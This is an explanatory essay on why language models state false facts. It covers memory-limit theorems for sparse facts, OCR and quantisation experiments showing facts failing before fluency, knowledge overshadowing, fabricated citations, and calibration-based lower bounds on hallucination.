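A Bloom filter can only accept or reject a statement, while a language model can be more or less confident in it. In a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Guo and Li proved a theorem that covers both. They assume a universe of plausible statements, of which n, chosen at random, are true and the rest are false. The learner is trained on all the true ones, so gaps in the training data can't cause errors. It then scores any statement from 0 to 1 by its confidence that the statement is a fact. The theorem applies when facts are *sparse*, meaning they make up a tiny share of the universe, as real birthdays do among all possible pairs of names and dates.

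The facts' scores have one distribution and the non-facts' scores another. If the two were identical, the scores would be useless, and producing them would take no memory. The standard measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each fact, take its score, work out how many times more common that score is among facts than among non-facts, and take the base-2 logarithm. The KL divergence is the average over all facts:

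KL(F‖N) = Σ F(s) · log₂(F(s)/N(s)),

where F(s) is the share of facts with score s and N(s) is the share of non-facts with that score. If every fact had a score that was eight times as common among facts as among non-facts, the divergence would be 3 bits.

According to the theorem, the minimum memory per fact is the smallest possible KL divergence between two score distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. The proof, like the one for observed facts, starts from the limit that memory puts on the information in the learner's output. Guo and Li then calculate how much information a random statement's score gives about whether the statement is true. This amount, multiplied by the number of statements per fact, approaches the KL divergence as facts become sparser. They also prove that a learner can reach the minimum when there are very many facts.

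The 1978 result is the special case in which all facts and a share ε of non-facts get a score of 1. That score is then 1/ε times as common among facts as among non-facts, so the divergence is log₂(1/ε).

### One score for all facts and some non-facts

To find the best scores, we need a penalty for bad ones. *Log-loss* charges −ln s for a fact with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a non-fact, so confident mistakes cost the most. Pretraining uses the same kind of penalty for predicted tokens. Under log-loss, Guo and Li proved that there is only one best way to use a limited memory. All facts get the same high score, a fraction q of the non-facts get exactly that score too, and the remaining non-facts get 0. If the average loss is L₁ on facts and L₀ on non-facts, then

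shared score s = e^(−L₁), q = L₀ / (−ln(1 − s)), memory per fact = log₂(1/q).

If the average loss is 0.1 on facts and 0.01 on non-facts, and every fact gets the same score, that score is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. A non-fact with the same score has a loss of 2.35, and all other non-facts have zero loss, so about 0.4% of non-facts (0.01/2.35) get the high score. This requires about 7.9 bits of memory per fact. In a universe of a million statements with 1,000 facts, roughly 4,250 false statements would get the same score as the facts.

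The best learner gives no statement a middling score because it works like a filter. No fact fails the filter, so a statement that fails can safely get a 0. The memory has no information to separate the facts from the other statements that pass, so all of those that pass get the same score. A learner could keep a finer record and spread its scores out, but it would need more memory to achieve the same losses.

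A model therefore can't screen out these false statements by abstaining when its confidence is low. In the example, any threshold up to 0.905 accepts all the facts and all 4,250 false statements, and any higher threshold rejects them all. Giving facts more weight in training doesn't help either. It could raise the shared score to 0.99, but with 7.9 bits per fact, q would still be 0.4%, and the loss on non-facts would roughly double. Only more memory reduces q, and each halving requires another bit per fact.

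However, the learner could have used the same memory to accept fewer non-facts by forgetting some facts. Xu and colleagues proved that if a learner's scores carry R bits of information per fact and it accepts a share α of the facts, it must also accept at least a share 2^(−(R + h(α))/α) of the non-facts, where h is the entropy function from the formula for R(D). With 7.9 bits, a learner that accepts every fact must accept at least one non-fact in 235. If it accepted only half of the facts, the minimum would fall to about one in 220,000. A designer who cares more about false statements than about missing facts might well choose forgetting over hallucinating. Log-loss rules this out because a fact with a score of 0 has an infinite loss. Guo and Li's description of hallucination as the best use of limited memory is therefore true for log-loss, but not for memory limits in general.

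Eliminating false acceptances entirely would make the ratio in the KL formula infinite, because no non-fact would ever get the facts' score. In practice, the learner would need an exact list of the facts. For 1,000 facts, that takes about 11.4 bits per fact in a universe of a million statements, 21.4 in a billion and 31.3 in a trillion. Letting the learner miss some facts doesn't remove the problem, since even a single fact has to be distinguished from every other possible statement. By contrast, 7.9 bits per fact keep q at 0.4% in a universe of any size, though the number of accepted falsehoods grows with the universe, from 4,250 in a million to 4.25 million in a billion.

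The memory needed to reject every false statement therefore has no upper limit, but it grows slowly, by about 10 bits per fact each time the universe of possible statements becomes a thousand times larger. Perfect rejection is impossible only if that universe is infinite.

### Random strings and real ISBNs

Guo and Li tested the theory on very small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They used 15,145 facts, each a random string of 15 letters from the 26¹⁵ possible. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 weights. In each of 30,000 rounds of training, a model saw all the facts and an equal number of new random strings labelled as false. Guo and Li then compared its scores for the facts with its scores for 200,000 other strings.

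Most false strings scored close to 0, but some scored as high as the facts, as the theory predicts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the models had reached. The models stored close to 2 bits per weight, so they were probably near capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar figure for invented biographies.

With so little memory per string, false acceptances were common. In one run, the scores carried about 1.8 bits per fact. With 1.8 bits, even a perfect learner would have to give more than a quarter of the false strings the same score as the facts. Listing the facts exactly would take about 58 bits per fact. Weighting the facts four times as heavily in training made the problem worse by reducing the information in the scores to about 1.6 bits per fact. Guo and Li conclude that training should emphasise rejecting non-facts.

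They also varied the share of possible strings that were facts. When it was 0.3% or 3%, the models were 12% to 20% above the minimum, but when it was 30%, the gap grew to between 40% and 45%. That is reassuring for sparse facts. (The paper gives 0.3% as the share in the main experiment too, which doesn't fit 26¹⁵ possible strings.)

In a second experiment, the researchers used LoRA adapters to train Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, to recognise 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit ID numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. To make false ISBNs, they took the first four digits from a real one, chose the next eight at random and calculated the correct final check digit. All twelve runs came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum. In one run, the scores carried 3.44 bits per ISBN, which would leave at least 9% of the false ISBNs with the same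 score as real ones.

Pretraining made the model learn faster, but it didn't bring the final results any closer to the minimum. One reason is that the false ISBNs had the same structure as the real ones. They all had valid check digits, so even a model that knows how ISBNs work couldn't reject them without remembering books.

The adapters probably had unused capacity, which was also the weakness of the random-digit experiments by Wang and colleagues. The larger adapters had twice as many weights as the smaller ones but stored only about a quarter more information per fact (3.6 bits compared with 2.8). The theorem still applies because it concerns the information a model stores, not its capacity. These runs show what errors look like when a model has stored too little, but they don't show that it ran out of capacity. The tiny transformers are better evidence of a capacity shortage.

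### From random strings to real questions

**Real facts aren't uniformly random.** A person has exactly one birthday, while the theorem's random facts could include several for one name and none for another. Xu and colleagues use a birthday question, with one right answer among 365, as an example of sparse facts. But if the person is already known to be in the training data, 8.5 bits are enough to store the right day exactly, regardless of the size of the universe. The number of bits needed grows without limit for a different task, distinguishing the people in the training data from all the other names a user could type.

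Structure can also help a model reject false statements by rule, as with the check digit. The theorem therefore matters most for details that follow no rule, on subjects that may or may not have appeared in the model's training data.

People don't ask about all statements equally often. In the example with a million statements, if questions were drawn evenly from the universe, about four in five accepted statements would be false, because non-facts are so numerous. If half of the questions were about facts, only about one in 236 would be false. The model and its memory are the same in both cases, so we can't work out from q alone how often a user will meet a hallucination.

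The false statements that people ask about may also be harder to reject than random ones. A random string of 15 letters usually doesn't resemble any stored string, whereas a user may get a birthday wrong by only one day. A neural network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs, so it might accept nearly correct statements more often than the average non-fact. Guo and Li didn't test this.

No learner can beat the bound, but ordinary training isn't optimal and can fall short of it in many ways, including by forgetting facts. When Guo and Li put less weight on facts, the scores of both groups spread out instead of gathering at the predicted points. A threshold can then help somewhat, because it can remove part of the overlap by giving up the facts with the lowest scores. Thresholds fail completely for an ideal learner, but real scores may be more informative about which answers to trust.

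It is also uncertain how many bits a large model devotes to obscure facts. Guo and Li argue that it devotes few, since grammar and common facts take priority. They cite Pan and colleagues' tests on artificial biographies, where even the largest model, with about 253 million weights, correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7 million weights got nearly all of them wrong.

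**Judging a statement differs from writing one.** A model that only had to produce true statements could store a few hundred facts in full and repeat them, without ever judging any other statement. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner with limited memory that must end up with a set of strings containing no false ones, though it may leave out some true ones. The strings follow rules that a simple machine can check, so the results don't carry over directly to random facts. But the framework illustrates how a model can avoid errors by leaving statements out when it generates, which it can't do when it has to judge whatever statement it is given.

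A chatbot has less freedom because the user chooses the subject. Before it gives a date for a name, it must somehow determine whether it has learned one. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a model can't distinguish incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in pretraining will lead it to generate some of the incorrect ones.

Xu and colleagues' experiments are closer to text generation than Guo and Li's. They trained small transformers only to predict the next token in true statements, then scored each statement by the probability of its last token. When the threshold was low enough to accept every fact, the models could also accept false endings, though larger models accepted fewer. So the problem can arise even when a model isn't explicitly trained to judge statements.

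Commercial and open models often do much worse with a made-up term when asked to explain it than when asked whether it exists. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names to make more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", that didn't occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. On a sample of about 1,000 terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain in 6% of cases when asked whether a term existed, but in 42% when asked what it meant. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting, the figures were 4% and 55%.

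If a model can say that a term doesn't exist, a false match in its memory is a poor explanation for why it then defines the term. The wording of the question evidently matters, since "What does it mean?" presupposes that the term has a meaning. However, the low error rates on existence questions may overstate what the models know. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on rare real ones (a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for common ones). A model that denies the existence of anything unfamiliar would pass the existence test without remembering which rare terms are real.

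Model size didn't have the simple effect that extra memory has in the theorem either. Llama 3.3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of the invented terms, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did for 26%. A larger model can store more facts, but whether it uses that knowledge to avoid defining invented terms depends on how its developers trained it.

Jung and Gonen also noticed that models sometimes described a different, real term without mentioning the switch. When asked about "deathinducing excitation", a model might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. The description could be accurate but about the wrong term, just as the scanner's false 8s were faithful copies of the wrong digit.

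## What fails first when the bit budget is cut

If language models state false facts because they lack bits, taking bits away should make their statements false before it makes their sentences ungrammatical. Some researchers have tested this by giving a model less information about a page it has to copy, and others by storing the model's weights less precisely. The page experiments are easier to interpret because, as with the scanners, anyone can compare the output with the original.

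### A page in 64 tokens

In October 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-OCR, a model that turns pictures of pages into text. Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, present it as a test of *optical compression*. Language models need much more computing power as their input grows, and a picture of a page can take up fewer tokens than the words on it. The smallest setting works like this:

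1. The program shrinks the picture of the page to 512 by 512 pixels.
2. The encoder divides the picture into 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. It condenses the patches into 64 *vision tokens*, each of which is a long list of numbers.
4. The decoder, a language model with 3 billion weights, takes the vision tokens as input and writes out the text.

The settings use 64, 100, 256 or 400 vision tokens per page. On English pages with 600 to 700 text tokens, the 64-token setting got 96.5% of the text right, with about 10 text tokens per vision token. On pages with 1,200 to 1,300 text tokens, or nearly 20 per vision token, it got only 59.1% right, while the 100-token setting got 87.1%. That longest group had only four pages.

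These ratios count tokens, not bits. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any text token in DeepSeek-OCR's vocabulary, so a page of 1,250 tokens takes at most about 21,000 bits. A vision token contains around a thousand numbers, so 64 of them can hold far more than 21,000 bits. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) describes a system that compresses the text into 64 tokens without first turning it into an image. It recovered 98.4% of the text at the ratio where DeepSeek-OCR recovered 59.1%.

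The picture is therefore probably the bottleneck. At four characters per token, the longest pages have about 5,000 characters, which leaves around 50 pixels per character, including margins. The small digits that the Xerox machines confused had 126 pixels each. Wei and colleagues also attribute the drop in accuracy to blur, and to the more complicated layouts of long pages. They add that formatting differences made the scores somewhat too low.

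One proposal is to use blur deliberately, by having a chatbot store old parts of a conversation as smaller and smaller pictures so that they fade as human memories do. But the decoder writes ordinary text however blurred its input is, so a user might not be able to tell a faded memory from a fresh one.

### Familiar words in place of the printed ones

In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy comes from the picture and how much from its knowledge of English. They made clean images of the text from a standard set of 112 pages. One altered version replaced key words with absurd ones, and another replaced the whole text with random letters.

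| Vision tokens | Ordinary text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| 100 | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| 256 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

Absurd words made almost no difference to accuracy with 256 tokens but lowered it by 11 percentage points with 64, so the model relied more on its knowledge of English when it had less visual detail. This makes its errors look plausible. The model changed "Squeaker" to "Square" and "rebound" to "rebroadcast". When the researchers shuffled the letters of "repeated" into "eepetadr", it wrote "expected".

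The random letters are not an entirely fair test, because they contain more information per character than English, so a lossy system should get more of them wrong at the same bit rate. They also include both capital and lowercase letters, some of which differ only in size. But the letters were evidently legible, since the score of PaddleOCR-v5, an older kind of system that locates and recognizes text in separate steps, fell only from 94.4% on ordinary text to 89.5% on random letters. The score of Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a much larger model that reads images and writes text, fell from 98.7% to 56.8%.

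The split between old and new designs is imperfect, though. MonkeyOCR's larger version kept 80% accuracy on random letters. Liang and colleagues count it among models that go straight from image to text, while Wei and colleagues list a smaller version among systems with separate steps. Another system with separate steps, MinerU, got under 10% of even the ordinary text right because it misidentified the layout.

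*MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) reports a closer test of the bit budget, varying image resolution. As resolution fell from 1,288 to 448, accuracy on scrambled text fell from 99.7% to 55.4%, and the accuracy gap between scrambled and coherent text widened. The gap was smaller when training also required the model to reconstruct the image. Training can therefore make a model keep more of the visual evidence, even when the input is poor.

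Liang and colleagues also put longer and longer stories on a single page. Their published example, from the 256-token setting, shows the order in which the output failed:

1. At 2,500 text tokens, the sentence was nearly right, but "Lin Mian" had become "Lin Man" and "Xingfu Road" had become "Yingxiu Road".
2. At 3,000, the sentence began with an invented remark about the growth of the internet and ended on "Kingfisher Road".
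3. At 3,500 and 4,000, the model repeated phrases over and over.
4. At 8,000, it wrote that the text was a placeholder for an image.
5. From 8,500, it produced only empty table code.

In this one example, substitutions appeared before obvious damage did, but the final collapse may have a different cause. DeepSeek-OCR was trained on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. Three of the four settings tested failed completely by about 8,500 tokens, even though one of them had more than six times as many vision tokens as another. The decoder may have reached a length it wasn't trained on.

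Real damaged pages raise the same problem. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, points out that the usual tests consist mostly of clean scans in modern language. A model can do well on them by exploiting regular patterns in language, but relying on those patterns becomes a weakness when the page is faded and the wording is old. The usual score, the *character error rate* (CER), can hide the resulting errors, since one wrong digit in a date raises it by only 0.05 percentage points on a page of 2,000 characters.

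An average error rate can also hide a few disastrous pages. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) compares two traditional recognizers, Tesseract and Kraken, with newer models on editions of Ancient Greek texts and on Arabic. Sampling made the worst errors worse for some of the newer models, most notably DeepSeek-OCR, whose character error rate with sampling averaged 12.9% and varied widely.

Training can make models less prone to guessing at illegible text. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) presents a model trained to account for its own uncertainty. On characters that were partly covered or unclear, it scored 61%, against 36% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers built both the model and the test, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other documents.

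### Rounding and deleting weights

The second group of experiments damages a model's own memory. *Quantisation* stores numbers with fewer bits. Developers usually keep a model's weights at 16 bits each, and many people run versions with about 4 bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The simplest method divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. For b bits,

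step = largest weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1).

If the largest weight is 0.7, rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. Rounding to 2 bits leaves only −0.7, 0 and 0.7, so the same weight becomes 0. Better methods, such as the widely used GPTQ, choose the rounding to keep each layer's output on sample text close to the original. *Pruning* instead sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers.

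Neither operation is quite the same as giving a model less memory from the start. A small model can learn to use its few bits well, while rounding disturbs every fact at once. Measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Morris and colleagues put the information in a model at about 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, so 4 bits should in principle be enough. Errors at 4 bits therefore probably come from the rounding rather than a lack of space.

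In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete statements of fact and checked how highly it ranked the right answer as the number of bits was reduced. At 4 bits, the right answer sometimes lost first place but typically stayed in the top five. At 2 bits, it fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model produced common words like "the" or a full stop.

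They then copied some of the original model's internal numbers into the quantised versions, at the last token of the subject's name. This restored much of the right answer's probability in the 4-bit model but did nothing for the 2-bit one. The 4-bit model could still process a fact when it received a clean signal, whereas the 2-bit model was broken throughout. A mild cut let another answer overtake the right one, and a severe cut produced visibly useless output. The study measured the rank of the right answer but not the plausibility of the wrong ones, so it is only an inference that the answers that overtook it were plausible.

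*Saying, Not Knowing* tested meaning and fluency separately in 27 ready-made models, each at several levels of quantisation. The models had to write sentences containing each of 429 rare words and, separately, define it. At about 2.6 bits per weight, a few versions failed at everything, and most models with more than about 3 billion weights did fairly well at both tasks. Models with fewer than 2 billion lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, usually several times the loss on the sentence task.

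Before quantisation, one small model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it wrote that "dirge" was not a recognised English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". The quantised version also wrote about friends who "decided to take a dirge through Europe". That sentence is grammatical, but a reader who knows the word can see the error, so it is a plausible substitution only for readers who don't.

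The sentence task was also much easier, because the prompt contained the word and the score only checked whether the model repeated it. The comparison with 100 common words is a better control. Small models lost more definitions of rare words than of common ones, and a difference between the two tasks can't explain that.

### Facts, reasoning and reading

It would be natural to expect quantisation to destroy facts before it damages reasoning, since a fact like a birthday has to survive exactly. The largest set of experiments gives the opposite result. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 293 quantised versions of Qwen3 and Llama-3 models on recall of facts, application of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted each kind of task with the formula

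−ln A = c · N^α · (log₂ B)^β · (log₂ C)^γ · G^δ.

A is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. N is the number of weights, B the bits per weight, C the amount of sample text used in quantisation, and G the number of weights that share a step size. The exponent β, which measures sensitivity to bits, was −0.96 for recall and −1.36 for reasoning in Qwen3. By this formula, going from 4 bits to 3 would reduce a score of 50% to about 42% for recall and 39% for reasoning. That difference is small, and the exponents were even closer in Llama-3, at −1.60 and −1.65.

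At 2 bits, the difference between recall and reasoning became large. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights could still recall facts if the researchers used small groups of weights and enough sample text, but no setting restored their reasoning. Smaller groups require extra bits because each group needs its own step size. The same researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B lost all recall at 2 bits, but a more careful method can preserve some of it.

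Pruning can produce an even wider gap between knowledge and reasoning. In *UniComp* (2026), pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its original score on knowledge but only 40% on reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. *ACE-Compression* (2026) likewise finds that quantisation leaves broad exam knowledge fairly stable, though pruning in regular patterns damages it more.

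Much of this gap may come from the tests. *UniComp* tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and recognizing a fact in a list of options takes less information than producing it. In a reasoning problem, by contrast, a model can go wrong at any step. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete ten steps without error only about 60% of the time. A small loss of accuracy at each step can therefore look like a large loss of reasoning ability.

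Pruning can damage a model's recall of facts before it damages its ability to use information in the prompt. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) tested six models with up to 33 billion weights. Removing more than 30% of the weights hurt recall. At higher levels of pruning, the models could still answer questions if the prompt contained the evidence, and they could still learn a task from examples in the prompt after 60% to 70% of the weights were removed.

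Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found a similar pattern with another kind of quantisation. They rounded four models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing text, to 4 bits. At the best settings, closed-book accuracy fell by 10% to 23%, while accuracy on questions about a short passage in the prompt fell by at most 6%. *Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6% to 16%. Accuracy fell more on questions about long documents than on those about short passages, so having the answer in the prompt protected accuracy only partly.

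This experiment suggests that cutting bits can make facts inaccessible without erasing them. The main runs left the weights untouched, so the lost facts must still have been in them, but the model couldn't retrieve them through the rounded calculation. Random noise did the same kind of damage, and on Llama-3.2-3B it did far more. Of the 777 questions the original model answered correctly, the model with rounded activations missed 227 and the model with noise of the same overall size missed 506, although their perplexities were almost equal. Two models can therefore be about equally good at predicting text while one gives far more wrong answers.

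Whether facts fail before fluency matters more to the compression account than whether they fail before reasoning. There is good evidence that facts fail before fluency, at least for mild cuts to the bit budget. Studies disagree about whether facts fail before reasoning, and the answer depends heavily on how they test each skill.

Studies also disagree about which facts are lost first. For each model, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three could answer each question. The models lost 43% to 51% of the answers that no other model gave. Of the answers that all three others gave, most models lost 6% to 9%, and the weakest lost 19%. This fits the theory that models store rare facts least securely.

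Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found the reverse. They applied 11 methods of quantisation and pruning to three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and grouped questions by the popularity of their subjects. The compressed models were still most accurate on popular subjects, but they had lost a larger share of their accuracy there than on obscure ones. This pattern was consistent on one set of questions and much less consistent on a second.

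The results may conflict because the two studies measure rarity differently, though neither study tested this. A model can get some answers about obscure people right by guessing, for instance by inferring a nationality from a surname. Such a guess doesn't depend on a stored fact, so it may survive quantisation. Wu and colleagues would count it as obscure knowledge, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu would count it as widely known if their other models guessed the same way.

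Overall accuracy can hide how many individual facts change. Even with mild compression, Wu and colleagues' models got wrong 22% to 35% of the questions in the first set that they had previously answered correctly. Their median confidence in these new errors was around 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the confidence scores would have given little warning of many of them.

### What takes the place of the truth

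A fluent wrong answer need not be close to the truth. Some researchers think that language models replace rare facts with similar but more common ones, much as the scanners replaced a 6 with a similarly shaped 8. They call this *knowledge overshadowing*. Suppose a hundred sentences in the training text place a company's sales office in Oslo, and one places its repair office in Bergen. A model that makes this error would answer Oslo when asked where the repair office is.

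*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) tested the idea by training existing models on sets of statements in which one kind outnumbered another. The models often gave the common answer in place of the rarer one, even though they had seen both in training. In every task, they made this error more often as the imbalance grew. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that the error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the imbalance, so going from 10:1 to 100:1 adds about as many errors as going from 1:1 to 10:1. The error rate rises in the same way when the two statements share more of their wording.

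These errors are clear cases of substitution, since the wrong answer is a right answer to a similar question. They don't seem to come from too little memory, because in both papers larger models made more of them, even though a larger model has more room for the rare statement. Larger models may instead learn the common pattern so well that they apply it to the exceptions.

Evidence from ordinary questions is weaker. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that when a model gave the wrong person, place or other entity, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in about 40% to 70% of cases. For example, a model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a better-known director. But if the right and wrong answers came at random from the same pool, the wrong one would be more popular about half the time, so the lower end of that range shows no preference for popular answers.

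The PopMCQ benchmark, described in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), offers a better control because it keeps each question and its correct answer fixed while changing how famous the wrong options are. Models tended to choose famous wrong options over less famous right ones. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois when the answer was Marie de' Medici. But a multiple-choice test supplies the wrong answers, all of them well formed, so it can't show that a model would produce a plausible wrong answer without options to choose from.

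*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports the opposite result for questions that make a model choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that the models got wrong. The models were therefore less likely to choose the wrong scientist when that scientist was the more famous one, possibly because they had stored enough information about famous scientists to rule them out.

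Whether the substitute is related to the subject also depends on how well known the subject is. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that draw on associations with the subject from those that don't. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were right, 14% were wrong but associated, and 34% were wrong and unassociated. For the least popular, 94% were wrong and unassociated. So when a model has almost no information about a subject, it rarely confuses one stored fact with another and is more like the decoder that fills a gap with a random digit.

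Invented names provide a more direct measure of similarity. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined 5,647 invented package names for the programming language Rust. Of these, counting repeats, 86% were within five single-character edits of a real package name. Many differed only in details such as capitalization or hyphenation. Package names are often short, though, and five edits can turn a short word into a completely different one. The researchers also note that earlier studies of Python and JavaScript found fewer near misses.

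**Fabricated citations.** Researchers can check which parts of a citation a model gets wrong. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) had several models write references on 50 computer science topics from memory, about 12,000 per model. In every model, the authors' names were the least accurate part. The compression account would suggest this, since names are hard to predict from a topic, but papers' digital identifiers are also hard to predict, and the models got those right more often. Author lists may just offer more opportunities for error. The test also required the models to fill in every field, which encouraged them to invent something.

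Fabricated references often contain real parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, and many of the fabrications attached real authors to titles that didn't exist. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a reference in a published computing education paper that had a real title and venue but credited prominent researchers in the field who hadn't written the work. The study confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At one conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

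*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Two-thirds were entirely invented, with suitable titles and believable journal names. One had a valid identifier belonging to an unrelated paper, so a reader who checked only that the identifier existed would have accepted the citation.

Published papers are a biased sample because authors and reviewers could remove anything that looked wrong. They can show that plausible fabrications get past experts, but not how often models produce garbled ones. *Predictable Confabulations* avoids this problem by testing models directly. When small models had to recall references on obscure topics, they produced what the paper calls "templated fabrication", which follows the standard form of a reference but with invented details.

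## Hallucinations that compression does not explain

A model might be unable to give a date or an author's name for reasons other than too little memory. The training data may never have contained the fact, or the weights may hold it but the question may not elicit it. We also need to explain why the model guesses when it could abstain. Four explanations compete with compression here, and none of them requires a shortage of memory.

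### Facts missing from the training data

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that even a model with unlimited memory and perfectly accurate training text will state falsehoods if it is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to the statements a language model generates. Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates statement y, and p(y) the probability of y in the kind of text it learned from. The model is calibrated if, for every value z,

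average of p(y) over all statements with g(y) = z is z.

This is a modest requirement. A forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day meets it, and so does a model that gives every possible statement the same probability.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave too much probability overall to the statements it rates as more likely, scaling all those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the excess. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test, but less so after post-training.

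Suppose the training text consists of 100 notices, each giving one person's birthday. Eighty concern people who appear more than once, and 20 concern people who appear only once. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Remove one notice at random. The remaining 99 still contain its fact unless it was one of the 20 single notices, so the fact is missing from them 20% of the time.
2. The next notice from the same source is in much the same position as the one removed. It therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the training text lacks. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.
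3. A calibrated model must give at least about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.
4. It can't tell which of those statements are true. Each new person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so about 19.9% of the model's output will be false.

With enough memory, the model could recite all 100 notices, including the 20 single ones. The single notices matter because their number indicates how many facts the text left out.

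Kalai and Vempala's full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 · F/H − 7/√n.

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, C the miscalibration, F/H the number of true statements divided by the number of possible false ones, and n the number of training documents. The third term makes this version useless for birthdays, since one true date for every 364 false ones gives 300/364, or 0.82. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that works for birthdays and also covers questions and the answer "I don't know":

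error rate ≥ S − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here S is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. If N is 100 million, E is 364 (the number of wrong dates per person) and S is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. The bound is nearly tight, because a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about 20%.

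The later proof uses the model to classify possible answers. It labels a date "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and then tests these labels on an even mixture of right and wrong dates. A model that has never seen a person's birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, so every date is labeled invalid, including the right one, and half of the mixture is misclassified. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice its misclassification rate, which here means that nearly all of its answers are wrong.

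Neither proof limits the model's memory. Guo and Li's membership theorem makes the opposite assumptions: memory is limited, and the training data includes every true statement. Missing data and limited memory can therefore each produce false statements without the other.

The calibration bound doesn't apply to uncalibrated models, but they can still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that the data gives no reason to think one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if one in 1,000 unseen statements is true and unseen statements make up 5% of a model's output, we should expect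 nearly all of that 5% to be false. More training data doesn't help if the innovation rate stays the same.

These results apply only to arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch, not to facts that follow from a rule. Das and Srivastava also count a statement as true only if it could occur in the source of the training text, so by their definition a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia.

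Abstaining is a safer way to avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, and it isn't calibrated to ordinary text. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

Facts that appear many times in the training data provide the clearest test of whether an error comes from missing data or missing memory. Most published papers appear on their authors' websites, in indexes and in other papers' references, so most of their titles should appear more than once. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models invent references to them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the weights have to store much more than titles. Fabricated references are thus better evidence for compression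 than for missing data, though the model could also have stored the titles and failed to recall them. A birthday printed in a single obituary can't separate the two explanations, because the obituary may not have been in the training data, and a model short of space would drop such a rare fact first.

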